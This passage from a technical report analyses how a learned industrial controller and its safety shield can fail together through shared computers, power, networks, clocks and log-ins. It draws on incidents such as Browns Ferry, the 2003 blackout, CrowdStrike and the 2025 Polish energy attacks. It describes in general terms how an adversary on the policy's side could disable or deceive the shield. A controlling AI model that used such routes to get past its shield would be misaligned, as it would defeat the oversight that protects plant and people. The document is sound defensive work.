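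For the separator, a direct measurement is the best of the three options, and few plants with a simple limit on level, pressure or temperature have a good reason to put an estimator between the instrument and the shield. Other systems need an estimator. A relay can disconnect an overloaded line using only the current it measures locally, but no single instrument shows whether a whole grid is about to become unstable. In such cases, the money is best spent on giving the shield enough measurements of its own to make the estimate without the policy's data.

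## Shared computers, power supplies and rooms

Bad readings and bad estimates mislead a shield that is running. A shared computer can stop it from running at all.

Suppose one computer runs both the separator's policy and its shield. The level is 60 cm, liquid enters at 0.02 cubic metres a second, and the policy has just opened the valve fully. The shield correctly allowed this command because a fully open valve requires a level of only 42 cm. Then the computer hangs. The output module, which drives the valve, keeps sending the last value it received, and the level falls by half a centimetre a second. The fallback should start after 36 seconds, when the level reaches 42 cm, but no program is running to start it. The level passes the safety system's trip point after one minute and reaches the outlet after two.

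The weak point in this example is the recoverable set, which assumes that the fallback starts in time. Every command the shield passes therefore relies on the shield still running a second later, even though every instrument works and the policy has made no mistake.

A moderate last command is only a little safer. If the valve stays half open and the inflow drops by a quarter, the level falls from 60 to 30 cm in four minutes.

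Much therefore depends on what the valve does when the commands stop. Engineers can usually set an output module either to hold its last value or to move to a preset one, and they can fit a spring that shuts the valve when its signal or air supply is lost. Holding the last value avoids disturbing the plant every time a computer briefly stops sending commands. Shutting the valve prevents gas blow-by, but the level then rises by 3 metres in ten minutes, and somebody has to take over before liquid leaves with the gas.

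The effect of a shield failure also depends on how the shield is connected. If the policy's commands pass through the shield to reach the valve, a shield that stops working blocks them even when the policy is working, and the valve keeps following the last command it received. If the policy commands the valve directly and the shield only interrupts, the policy keeps running unguarded after the shield stops working, with no visible effect on production.

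### What two programs on one machine share

| Shared part | How it can silence the shield while the last command stays in force |
|---|---|
| Processor | A hardware fault or overheating halts all its cores |
| Memory | The policy's traffic slows the shield until its answer comes too late |
| Operating system | A faulty driver crashes it, and both programs stop |
| Accelerator, the chip that speeds up neural networks | Its driver hangs and blocks the computer, or a shield with a learned part waits for a result |
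| Scheduler, which decides what runs next | The policy overruns its time and the shield misses its turn |
| Hypervisor | It crashes or pauses both virtual computers |
| Security agent | It crashes the machine, or mistakes the shield for malware and blocks it |
| Power | The computer loses its supply while the output module keeps its own |
| Location | Heat, water or fire stops the computer, but the output module is elsewhere |

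Memory is the least obvious shared resource. *Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems* (Bak, 2013) treats competition for memory as the main problem with using ordinary commercial computers for control. Other processor cores and attached devices use the same memory, which makes calculation times unpredictable. A shield that needs 10 milliseconds in every test may need far longer when the policy's network processes an unusual amount of data. The separator can tolerate much of this delay because it runs on a one-second cycle, but an aircraft that needs dozens of corrections a second cannot.

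### From one operating system to dedicated hardware

Many early versions of Simplex ran the complex controller, the backup and the switch between them as applications on one computer. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, point out that these designs protect the plant only from errors in the complex controller's own logic. If the operating system stops, both the complex controller and the backup stop.

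System-Level Simplex moved the verified part off that computer and into a hardware circuit, which has no operating system to crash. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) describes the design, which was intended to keep the plant under safe control despite faults in the application, the operating system and the microprocessor. The design process checks a description of the architecture and generates the code for the circuit.

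They tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting its base. This is a demanding test of a controller going silent, because the pole falls almost at once without corrections. The design withstood the faults they injected into the control software and the operating system. Their pacemaker study compared the safety guarantees of the new design with those of a previous-generation pacemaker, so it shouldn't count as a second set of fault tests. Bak (2009) added an industrial case in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, using model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a model, to verify the switching logic before generating the circuit.

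Jagtap and colleagues later compared the designs on seven kinds of fault. A Simplex that runs as applications on one computer tolerates the three that are faults of the complex controller: no output, full voltage in the wrong direction and output at the wrong time. It tolerates none of the other four: a program hogging the processor, a program hogging another resource, the operating system freezing and the computer rebooting. System-Level Simplex tolerates all seven.

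Fully isolating the shield from the controller requires two boards. Giving the shield its own core on a shared chip falls well short of that. Jagtap and colleagues explain that the cores of most commercial chips share so much hardware that a fault in the most privileged core can change the power and clock settings of every core.

### Restarting the whole computer

A second board adds expense, takes up space and uses power, so some researchers instead use a single computer that can recover from faults. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues restart the whole computer and reload all its software from read-only memory as soon as a safety-critical task misses its deadline.

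The order of the tasks already gives some protection. In each cycle the safe controller runs first and writes its command to the actuator's buffer. The complex controller runs next, and the decision module runs last. The decision module replaces the safe command with the complex controller's command only if the latter passes the check. If either of the last two tasks stalls, the safe command is already in place. The separator's shield could work the same way, writing "close" first and overwriting it once the policy's command has passed.

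A restart delays tasks by more than the time the computer is down, because interrupted tasks have to start again. Abdi and colleagues give an example of three tasks that take 1, 2 and 4 units of time and repeat every 3, 8 and 22 units respectively. The processor can run all three on schedule, but a single restart at time 10 makes the third task miss its deadline at time 22, even if the restart takes no time. The designer therefore has to leave time in the schedule to rerun interrupted tasks.

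Jagtap and colleagues build the restart into the definition of a safe command. A command counts as safe only if the plant stays within its limits and ends up recoverable both if the computer works normally for the next cycle and if it fails and the actuators hold the command until the restart finishes. They tested this on a model helicopter with three degrees of freedom and on a simulated pendulum, with a 50-millisecond cycle. The computer originally took seconds to start. They cut this to below 250 milliseconds by changing the start-up software, and the design then tolerated all seven kinds of fault on one computer.

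For the separator, a restart of *r* seconds changes the shield's condition to

level ≥ 30 + (2 + *r*)*v* + 10*v*²

where *v* is now the larger of the actual and the commanded opening, because the valve keeps travelling toward the last command during the restart.

| Restart time | Level required, valve half open | Level required, valve fully open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 cm | 42 cm |
| 0.25 seconds | 33.6 cm | 42.3 cm |
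| 20 seconds | 43.5 cm | 62 cm |
| 3 minutes | 123.5 cm | 222 cm |

On a small controller that restarts in a quarter of a second, the method restricts the policy almost not at all. It is unworkable on an ordinary server that takes three minutes to restart, because at the target level of 60 cm the valve could open only 16 per cent, and the normal inflow requires 50 per cent. Jagtap and colleagues acknowledge that no safe set exists for some plants and restart times.

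Their guarantee also rests on assumptions that matter more for a compromise than for a fault. These are that the hardware is reliable, that faults can stop the safety tasks but never alter their output, and that no new fault occurs in the first moments after a restart. Abdi and colleagues also assume that faults do not alter the sensor readings. An adversary can violate all of the software assumptions. Reloading from read-only memory removes malware that exists only in working memory, but it also restores the weakness that let the malware in. The adversary can therefore attack again as soon as the computer is running, and can keep it restarting.

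### What a watchdog can and cannot detect

These designs detect trouble with a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless a program resets the timer before it runs out. A watchdog can also cut the signal to a valve so that a spring shuts the valve.

How much a watchdog timer detects depends on which program resets it. If any healthy program may do so, other programs can keep resetting the timer for months after the shield has failed. Jagtap and colleagues prevent this by having the decision module store its result with the number of the current cycle. At the end of the cycle, a separate task reads both and, only if the number is current, sends the command to the actuator and resets the timer. Abdi and colleagues use timestamps. A monitoring task wakes when a safety task should have finished and resets the timer only if it finds a recent completion time. If the operating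 system has frozen, the monitoring task never wakes, so the timer still expires.

| What happens on the shield's computer | Does a timer of this kind react? |
|---|---|
| The operating system freezes | Yes |
| The shield's task stops while other programs run | Yes |
| The policy delays the shield past its deadline | Yes |
| The shield calculates on time from a frozen level reading | No |
| A memory error changes the 30 in the formula to 3 | No |
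| An adversary runs a false shield that finishes on time | No |

A watchdog timer checks whether an action happened on time, but not whether the action was correct. A timer on the same chip as the processor may also share the processor's clock and power supply, so an external timer detects more faults.

The shield's formula should include the waiting time. If the timer waits three seconds without a signal before shutting the valve, the level falls by up to another 3 cm, and the required level with the valve fully open is 45 cm. Lengthening the wait, as engineers are sometimes tempted to do after a few needless trips, raises this requirement. At 21 seconds it is 63 cm, which is above the target level.

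### Two domains under one hypervisor

Neural networks brought back the one-computer design because they usually run on large operating systems such as Linux, with many third-party libraries. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) treat all this software as untrustworthy and confine it to one of two domains on a single chip, separated by a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware. The "rich" domain runs the network, and the "safe" domain runs the monitor and a simple backup controller. Only the safe domain reads the safety-relevant sensors and drives the motors. The network receives measurements through one channel and returns its command through another.

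The first plant was a pendulum on a rotating arm, with a cycle of 4 milliseconds. The rich domain had three processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory. The safe domain had one core and 256 megabytes, and ran a small real-time operating system. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked how close the pendulum was to a state from which the backup could not recover it, and whether a fresh command had arrived from the network.

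In 10,000 measurements, no single step of the safe domain's work took more than 4 microseconds. The full trip through the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest trip left only 24 microseconds of the cycle, which is a very small margin because the maximum was measured, not proven. A late command should do no harm, since the monitor detects that it is missing and the backup takes over. The wide spread in trip times is a good reason to keep the shield out of the network's domain.

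The second plant was a rover that drove down a corridor and measured distances with a laser scanner. A small message took 10 microseconds or less to go from one domain to the other and back in over 99 per cent of cases, while each cycle lasted 100 milliseconds. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe domain ordered a stop within one cycle. They also simulated an attack by letting an outside user double the network's speed commands, to 2 metres a second. The safe domain limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

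Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not be a proper cyber-attack. The test checked whether the safe domain copes with bad commands, which the shield's ordinary logic handles. Nobody tried to break out of the rich domain, which the hypervisor is meant to prevent. The paper does not detail the hypervisor's security features, and three of its seven authors declare financial ties to the company that makes it. This doesn't mean the isolation is weak, but evidence that it is strong has to come from elsewhere.

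Despite the isolation, both domains still depend on the same chip, hypervisor and power supply. On the rover, the monitor and the network used the same laser scanner, and the paper does not address sensor faults. Both of the rover's domains also ran the same version of Ubuntu Linux, so they could share a flaw, although the safe domain's version was cut down and had no internet access.

Nesti and colleagues reject separate computers because autonomous vehicles have limited space, weight and power budgets. That argument is fair for a drone, but a gas plant has room for another small controller, so its owner needs a different reason to run the learned controller and its shield on the same computer.

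### Virtual controllers and hot standby

A virtual controller runs the program of an industrial controller as software on a standard server. Siemens sells one, the S7-1500V, and Audi uses virtual controllers in car production. Companies share servers this way because one set of servers can replace many separate hardware controllers, and staff can copy, test and update the virtual controllers centrally. If a server fails, its virtual controllers can also restart on another.

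This flexibility can undo a separation without anyone noticing. Suppose the separator's policy and shield run on different servers. If one server fails, the management software restarts its virtual machines on the other, and the policy and shield then share one machine while the operator's screen looks normal. Owners can set a rule that keeps the two apart, but they should check whether it is absolute or only a preference, because the software overrides a preference when a server fails.

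Many plants also use hot standby, in which a second controller runs the same program, copies the first one's state every cycle and takes over if the first fails. This works very well against worn-out hardware. Suppose a controller's hardware fails once in ten years, its software stalls once in ten years, and a repair takes eight hours. With a standby, both sets of hardware are down together about once in 55,000 years. The software still stalls once in ten years, because the standby runs the same program on the same inputs and has just copied the state that caused the stall, so adding the standby only halves the number of stops. If the program is compromised, the standby copies the compromised version too.

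The best-known case is the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. According to the joint American and Canadian task force, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled shortly after 14:14. At 14:41 the server running it failed, and everything on it moved automatically to the backup, including the alarm software, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. The operators did not know the alarms had stopped working, so they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was in order while one transmission line after another went out of service. By about 16:15, some 50 million people had lost power.

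A standby shield must not inherit all of the state of the shield it replaces. If it started from its own fresh readings, it would avoid a stall caused by corrupted state, though there would be a small jolt when it took over. It would still be exposed to any error that the current readings trigger.

The analogy is imperfect because the alarm software controlled nothing, so no last command persisted when it stalled. The lines failed for unrelated reasons, several of them after sagging into trees. In the formula *f* × *p* + *c*, the stall raised *p*, and the demands arose independently of it. The same servers also ran automatic generation control, which adjusts power stations to electricity demand, and the utility lost that too while both servers were down. That loss is closer to a policy and shield stopping together.

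### Separate supplies, same weakness

Separate computers often share a power source. The usual remedy is to give each one a battery-backed supply. The Forsmark nuclear power plant in Sweden had such a supply for each of its four safety trains.

On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard disconnected reactor 1 from the grid and sent a voltage surge into the plant. The Swedish regulator's investigation found that the surge tripped two of the four battery-backed supplies, although their batteries were intact. Two of the four emergency diesel generators then started but did not connect, because the equipment that measured their speed took its power from the supplies that had failed. The control room lost some of its displays. Staff connected the two generators by hand after a little over 20 minutes.

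The other two trains worked, and two were enough to cool the reactor. But all four supplies had the same design, so a slightly different surge might have tripped them all. If the separator's policy and shield have separate battery supplies of the same model, with the same settings and incoming line, they resemble Forsmark's trains. Using a different model of supply for the shield would help, as would a supply that isolates its output from surges on the incoming line.

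Unlike a reactor, which needs electricity for cooling long after it has shut down, the separator's valve needs no power to be safe if a spring closes it. A complete loss of power is therefore among the milder events for gas blow-by. A partial loss is worse, because if the computer loses power while the output module stays powered and holds the last value, an open valve stays open. An owner can remove this case cheaply by feeding the shield and the output module from the same supply, one of the few cases where sharing equipment is safer than separating it.

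### One cable room

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame ignited the foam sealing the opening. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including cables for systems meant to back each other up. Reactor 1 lost its emergency core cooling, and the operators kept the core covered with pumps intended for other purposes. The US regulator later required plants to protect redundant cables from a single fire, for example with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours, or with 20 feet of space free of combustible material plus detectors and automatic extinguishers.

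A drawing of the plant's logic would have shown these systems as independent. Likewise, a drawing of the separator may show two transmitters, two computers and two signal paths, even though all the cables run through one tray above the vessel. Engineers can discover the shared tray only by tracing the cables on site.

Browns Ferry needed working cables to run its pumps, whereas the separator's shield only has to let a valve close, which usually happens if the valve's cable burns through. But damaged insulation can also connect a wire to a live one beside it. This fault, called a hot short, could hold the valve open without a command. The safety system's own shutdown valve helps only if its cables take a different route.

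### One security agent on every machine

Physically separating machines does not protect them from a fault in software they all run. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed an update for its security agent, which runs in the Windows kernel. By CrowdStrike's analysis, a new detection rule made the agent examine a twenty-first input when the program had supplied only twenty. The agent read memory out of bounds and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, in airlines, hospitals, banks and factories on several continents.

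If the policy's computer and the shield's computer both run such an agent, they can stop within minutes of each other, even if their rooms and power supplies are completely separate. A hot standby that runs the agent stops too. Restarting did not reliably help, because many machines kept reloading the faulty file and crashing until somebody removed it by hand. Restart-based recovery avoids this failure only if the stored software is sound and updates cannot change it.

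The comparison applies to only some of the equipment. Dedicated industrial controllers and certified safety systems generally don't run such an agent, and this update didn't affect Macs or Linux machines. The computers at risk are the ones that tend to come with learned controllers, such as standard servers, the hosts of virtual controllers and the operators' screens. The agent does stop real attacks, so it would be wrong to leave it off all of them. It makes more sense on the policy's computer, which has more connections and less need to keep running, than on a small shield with nothing else installed.

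### Partition, second computer or second room

A rough example illustrates how much each separation reduces failures that stop both the policy and the shield. Suppose that software hangs cause 0.2 such failures a year when everything runs on one operating system, the hardware or hypervisor causes 0.05, the power supply 0.02, and heat, water or fire in the room 0.005. These figures are invented, but their order is plausible for an ordinary industrial server.

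| Arrangement | Stops of both a year | What an adversary on the policy's side needs to reach the shield |
|---|---|---|
| One operating system | 0.275 | Administrator rights on it |
| Partition under a hypervisor | 0.075 | A flaw in the hypervisor, or its management login |
| Separate computer | 0.025 | A second break-in, which is easier if both run the same software or accept the same login |
| Separate computer, power and room | Near 0 | The same as with a separate computer |

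The last figure leaves out identical software and agents, which can stop both machines wherever they stand.

Of the single changes, the partition protects most against faults and the second room protects least. A watchdog that detects nine in ten of the stops on the single computer and shuts the valve each time leaves 0.0275 dangerous stops a year, about as many as a second computer would. However, it causes more shutdowns, and it works only because the separator has a safe position that needs no computer. An aircraft or a power grid has no such position, so its fallback has to keep calculating, and a second computer with its own power supply helps far more.

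The ranking of these measures changes when the threat is a compromise. A watchdog adds almost nothing, because an adversary has no reason to stop sending the signal it monitors. A second room stops only someone who is physically on site. The largest gain comes from moving the shield from a partition to a separate computer, but only if the adversary has to compromise that computer separately. A hypervisor has to resist every program in the policy's domain for years, and whoever runs its management console controls both the policy and the shield. A small shield controller with the hardwired command signal described earlier avoids both problems.

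For the separator, this suggests giving the shield its own small controller, in the same cabinet if necessary, with an external watchdog that lets the valve close. Using a second room can wait until the owner has traced the cables.

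## Shared networks and clocks

If the separator's shield has its own computer, the policy, the shield and the instruments have to exchange messages. Suppose one Ethernet network carries the level readings, the policy's proposed valve positions, the shield's output and the signal that sets the clocks. Heavy traffic can delay or block messages for both the policy and the shield, and an intruder in one computer can use the network to reach the other. Both computers may also depend on the same services, such as a time server, a name server that translates device names into network addresses, or a directory that checks log-ins.

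### Late and missing readings

The shield's formula assumes that the level reading is current. If the reading is *d* seconds old, the level may have fallen by up to *v* × *d* centimetres since then, so the shield should require

last reading ≥ 30 + (2 + *d*)*v* + 10*v*²

where *v* is the largest opening the valve may have reached in the meantime. After a reading of 60 cm, the shield can wait 18 seconds for the next one if the valve is fully open, and 53 seconds if it is half open.

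Many control programs handle a missing reading more simply, by reusing the last one. This avoids a disturbance whenever the network drops a message, and it does little harm for a second or two. If it goes on for a minute, it has the same effect as a frozen transmitter, even though the transmitter is working.

Suppose the reading in the earlier example stuck at 70 cm because the network had stopped delivering level readings but still carried valve commands. A shield that keeps using the last reading lets the vessel empty, as before, but one that accounts for the reading's age closes the valve after 28 seconds, when the true level is still above 58 cm.

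A network can also deliver readings late without losing any. If a gateway that stores and forwards messages falls 30 seconds behind, a reading still arrives every second, but each one is 30 seconds old. A timer that only checks whether something has arrived will not detect the delay, so the shield must also check the age of each reading. Either the transmitter adds a time stamp, or the shield sends a number with each request, accepts only a reading that returns the same number, and times the wait on its own clock. Safety protocols for industrial networks use counters or time stamps of this kind. They can detect a delay but not prevent it, so they go to a safe state if no valid message arrives in time.

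The shield's command to close the valve may also have to cross the network. If heavy traffic blocks the command, the valve stays open unless its output module is set to close it after a period without messages. This wait adds to the delay from old readings. If the shield accepts readings up to 5 seconds old and the output module waits another 5 seconds, the level required with the valve fully open rises from 42 to 52 cm.

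### Browns Ferry Unit 3

On 19 August 2006, network traffic stopped two pumps that circulated water through the core of reactor 3 at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. Each pump had a variable-frequency drive, which sets the motor's speed, with its own microprocessor controller. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) reports that both drive controllers stopped responding. The controller for the condensate demineralizer, a water purification unit, failed at the same time, although it was a redundant pair. All these controllers were on the plant's internal computer network.

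Without the pumps, the reactor had too little flow for its power, which can make a boiling-water reactor unstable. The operators shut it down by hand, as plant procedures required.

According to the notice, traffic can stop a controller because every device on such a network has to spend time reading each broadcast message, even one meant for another device. With too many messages, a device responds late or locks up. In later tests by staff, the drive controllers failed at traffic levels that the plant's 10-megabit network could carry.

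Nobody established where the traffic came from. The demineralizer controller may have malfunctioned and flooded the network, but its supplier considered it likely that traffic from elsewhere had stopped the controller too. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2007) ruled out a cyber attack because the network had no outside connection and the controllers had no remote access. That inference is reasonable, but it is based on the network's design rather than an identified source.

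Having two pump controllers and a redundant pair did not help, because they shared a network. The separation between that network and the reactor's safety systems held. Only non-safety devices stopped responding, and all safety-related systems performed as designed, according to the letter. American rules require enough separation that credible failures in other systems do not prevent a safety system from doing its job.

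In the formula *f* × *p* + *c*, the overload added a demand to *f* but left *p* unchanged. If the safety systems had received their measurements over the same network, the event could have counted toward *c*. The plant's owner disconnected the pump drives from the network before restarting the reactor, and its corrective actions included firewalls to limit the traffic reaching each controller.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

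On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer-security teams, describes the substations that connect these farms to the grid. Each substation had a control unit that let the grid operator supervise the site remotely, and protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the faulty part. One device at the edge of the substation's network was both the firewall and the entry point for remote maintenance.

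The attackers reached the control units and the protection relays through this same device. Many sites had divided their networks into virtual subnets, but the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that enforced the division. They damaged the control units and, in two cases, protection relays, which shut down and would not restart. CERT Polska does not specify whether the relays had their own subnet, but a separate subnet would not have protected them because the attackers could open every subnet.

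The farms kept generating electricity even though the grid operators lost contact with them. This doesn't show that the damage to the relays was harmless, because a relay only has to act when a fault occurs. A farm can run normally without a working relay, just as the separator can run normally after its shield has stopped.

Passwords affected how much damage the attackers did. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may give an attacker access to all of them. The attackers tried and failed to break into some operator screens whose administrator password had been changed since installation, and they left those screens undamaged.

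In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed another attack from the same campaign, on a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route to a wind farm. Both sites were on a private mobile network run by the grid operator, and its settings let any connected device contact any other. The farm used a serial link between the grid operator and the farm's control unit, as the grid operator required, but the mobile router was also connected to the network behind the compromised firewall. From there, the attackers crossed the mobile network to the heating plant and stopped several of its controllers. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down, but the operators reacted quickly and no customer lost heat or power.

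The serial link met its requirement, but nobody had set a requirement for the router's other connection. CERT Polska now recommends blocking traffic between devices on such mobile networks and treating the networks as untrusted. The plant's staff first attributed the shutdown to a mistake by contractors working on site. Similar misattributions probably cause some compromises to be counted as faults in reliability statistics.

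### Shared log-ins, names and clocks

The attackers also hit a larger heat and power plant on the same day. According to CERT Polska's first report, they had obtained privileged accounts in the central log-in directory, which let them move freely between the organisation's systems. They used the directory's distribution function to send destructive software to the organisation's computers. The computers' security agent, the same kind of software that caused the CrowdStrike outage, blocked it.

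If the separator's policy and shield accept log-ins from one directory, an adversary who controls the directory can get into both, even through a firewall that permits only authorised users. A fault in the directory does less harm because both programs keep running, but operators may be unable to log in to take over the valve or release a latched shield. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, recommends that industrial systems have a directory separate from the office network's, and that operators have emergency accounts. For a shield, local accounts that don't depend on a directory are even simpler.

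A name server creates a similar dependency. If it fails, the policy and the shield may both be unable to find the level transmitter after a restart. If an adversary changes an entry, both may read a false transmitter. Entering the transmitter's address directly in the shield avoids this dependency.

On many industrial networks, an adversary can impersonate the transmitter. MeriTalk's *CISA Guides OT Operators to Ease Security Costs, Complexity* reports CISA's warning that many owners still use old protocols that check neither who sent a message nor whether someone changed it on the way. Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than two decades.

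A shared clock can defeat the check on old readings. Suppose the shield compares the transmitter's time stamp with its own clock and rejects readings more than 3 seconds old. If a time server sets only the shield's clock back by 30 seconds, the shield accepts readings up to 33 seconds old. With the valve fully open, the level can fall 33 cm in that time. If the server sets the shield's clock forward by 30 seconds, the shield rejects every reading and closes the valve, which is safe but stops production. An equal error in both clocks has no effect. The shield can catch the first error by also rejecting time stamps in the future, if fresh readings still arrive. It can avoid both problems by using the returned number described above, which needs no common clock.

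### Sampled measurements in digital substations

Power grids depend much more on accurate time. In a conventional substation, copper wires bring current and voltage signals to each relay. In a digital substation, a merging unit converts these signals into numbers, typically 4,000 times a second on a 50-hertz grid, and publishes them on a network. Under the IEC 61850 standard, any number of relays and controllers can use the same stream.

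One wrong setting in a merging unit can therefore give both a controller and the protection false readings. Suppose an engineer enters a scaling factor half the correct value, so that a line carrying 1,000 amperes appears to carry 500. A learned controller that directs power toward lines with spare capacity will load this one further. A relay meant to disconnect the line at 1,200 amperes will not trip until it carries 2,400. As with the separator's frozen transmitter, one error both overloads the line and delays its protection.

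Timing matters most for differential relays. These relays compare the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it, and disconnect the equipment if the two differ by too much. The samples they compare must be taken at the same instant. If the clocks of two merging units differ by *t* seconds, a healthy line on a 50-hertz grid seems to lose a fraction of its current equal to 2 sin(9,000° × *t*).

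| Difference between the clocks | Phase error | Current that seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 0.018° | 0.03% |
| 100 microseconds | 1.8° | 3% |
| 1 millisecond | 18° | 31% |

A relay set to act at a difference of 30 per cent would disconnect a healthy line because of a one-millisecond clock error. This is not necessarily a safe failure, because the line's load moves to its neighbours, which may then overload. If the merging units report that they have lost the common time, relays usually block the differential function instead, and the line stays in service without that protection.

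Within one substation, a single differential relay is safer with one shared clock than with two, because merging units that follow the same wrong clock still agree with each other. Setting half of them from a second clock would only add a way for the relay to fail. To make two relays independent, the owner has to give each its own complete set of merging units, network and clock.

Many substations get their time from navigation satellites, so one error can reach all of them at once. On 26 January 2016, after a satellite was retired, GPS broadcast time information that was off by about 13 microseconds. At 50 hertz, that is a phase error of about a quarter of a degree, far too little to trip a differential relay. An adversary who imitates the satellite signal near a substation's antenna could cause a larger error there. A relay that measures only the strength of the local current doesn't need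 a common time, so it makes a good backup if it also has its own current transformer and wiring.

### Zones and firewalls

IEC 62443 is the main series of security standards for industrial control systems. Its part 3-2 requires owners to divide the plant into zones and identify the communication paths (conduits) between them. Owners must put safety-related equipment in zones that are logically or physically separate from other equipment. If they cannot, they must treat the whole shared zone as safety-related.

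An owner who claims safety credit for the separator's shield but leaves it in the policy's zone must therefore manage the policy's computer as part of a safety zone, and every retraining of the policy is a change inside that zone. Claiming no credit may let the owner avoid this rule, but it doesn't make it any harder for an adversary to cross from the policy to the shield.

A firewall between the two zones protects better against faults than against compromise. It can drop excess traffic before the shield processes it, and the owner of Browns Ferry used firewalls this way after 2006. The Polish firewalls also admitted remote users, and anyone who controlled one could reach everything behind it. The firewall in front of the shield should therefore be a different device from the one that admits remote users, with a different administrator account.

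CISA's 2026 guide applies zero trust, which assumes an adversary is already inside and does not trust a device merely because of its place in the network. The guide recommends fine-grained boundaries around critical equipment, for example to separate control systems from safety systems. It warns that people can bridge an air gap or misconfigure a virtual subnet, so owners have to keep checking that a separation still works. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the National Security Agency released similar guidance in October 2026, mainly for defence and national security systems.

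CISA also recommends designing each zone so that its critical functions depend as little as possible on outside networks. An engineer can test this on the separator during a planned stop by unplugging every network cable that leaves the shield's zone and checking that the shield still closes the valve at the right level.

CISA makes two further recommendations in the guide about the conflict between security and availability. First, it generally prefers digital signatures, which show who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it, to full encryption, which can add delay and can stop communication altogether if a certificate expires. If the certificates of the policy and the shield expire on the same day, the expiry date is a common cause of failure. Second, CISA suggests that an owner who detects a compromise on a safety network should consider shutting down the plant, because the likely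 result is then a financial loss rather than an accident.

### A controller that has to write to the plant

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and partner agencies in five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on AI in industrial plants. It recommends pushing data out of the industrial network to the AI, so that the AI does not need permanent access into it, and using one-way transfer for data sent to business networks.

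The guidance tells owners to make sure that any process using AI can return to traditional automation or manual control, to set thresholds for doing so, and to add the AI's new ways of failing to their safety procedures. It also advises them to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because AI systems may respond too slowly. It says that people remain responsible for safety functions and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

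This advice suits one of the guidance's own examples, an AI that reads plant data and predicts when a machine will need maintenance. But the separator's policy sends a valve position every second, which is too often for a person to review each command. For AI that changes the control logic, the guidance suggests safety thresholds or alternative sensors that prompt a person to intervene. An alternative sensor is also useful for the separator, but the shield has to act on its readings directly because a person may not respond within the minute or so available.

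When the shield sends its readings and alarms to the policy's network, the same connection may also let commands reach the shield's computer. A one-way gateway prevents this, typically by having an optical transmitter on the shield's side and a receiver on the other, with no path back. How much this protects the vessel depends on the shield's other connections.

| How the shield reads the level | How it closes the valve | What an adversary on the policy's network can still do |
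|---|---|---|
| Over the policy's network | Over the policy's network | Falsify the reading and block the command |
| Over its own wire | Over the policy's network | Block the command |
| Over the policy's network | Over its own wire | Falsify the reading |
| Over its own wire | Over its own wire | Create demands, but not stop the shield from answering them |

The gateway therefore protects the shield's function only if the shield has its own measurements and its own route to the actuator. For the separator, that route can be a wire to a solenoid. The solenoid releases the air holding the valve open, and a spring then closes the valve.

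A shield that checks each command before passing it on still needs to receive the command. A second gateway pointing toward the shield could carry it, but would also deliver anything an adversary on the policy's computer sent. The hardwired current signal described earlier is much less risky because it carries only a number.

The separator's shield can also work without receiving the command, by measuring the level and the valve position itself and assuming that the policy is opening the valve as fast as possible. Because the valve takes 20 seconds to travel its full range, it can open by only 5 percentage points before the next check. With the valve half open, this assumption makes the shield act less than a centimetre earlier than if it had received a command to hold the valve still. The method works because the valve is slow. A circuit breaker operates in a fraction of a second, so a shield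 that detects a dangerous switching command only from its effects may act too late.

### Checked requests into the control system

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, designed the NAMUR Open Architecture for adding new software to existing plants. It leaves the core control system in place and sends data out through a one-way channel to a separate area for monitoring and optimisation. Software in that area cannot write directly to the core and must instead submit a request, which a function called Verification of Request checks before the control system acts on it.

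A learned controller would belong in the outer area. For the separator, the check could confirm that a request came from the policy's computer, is less than two seconds old, and contains only an outlet valve position between 0 and 100 per cent. An attacker on the policy's computer then could not use this path to change a trip setting or load a new program.

Fully opening the valve is valid at 60 cm but dangerous at 35 cm. To distinguish these cases, the check needs a trustworthy level reading and the recoverable set. That makes it another shield, which also needs its own measurements and its own route to the valve. A simpler design uses the verification function to restrict which settings the policy may change, and the shield to check whether a change is safe at the current level.

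## Shared engineering workstations and update paths

Engineers configure the function that checks the policy's requests, the shield and the safety system from an engineering workstation, a computer that runs the supplier's programming software. This is often a laptop. When *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) described the practice, many controllers had no network connection, so engineers had to plug in on site. A shield without a network cable therefore still exchanges data with other computers, a few hours at a time, through whatever laptop the technician brings.

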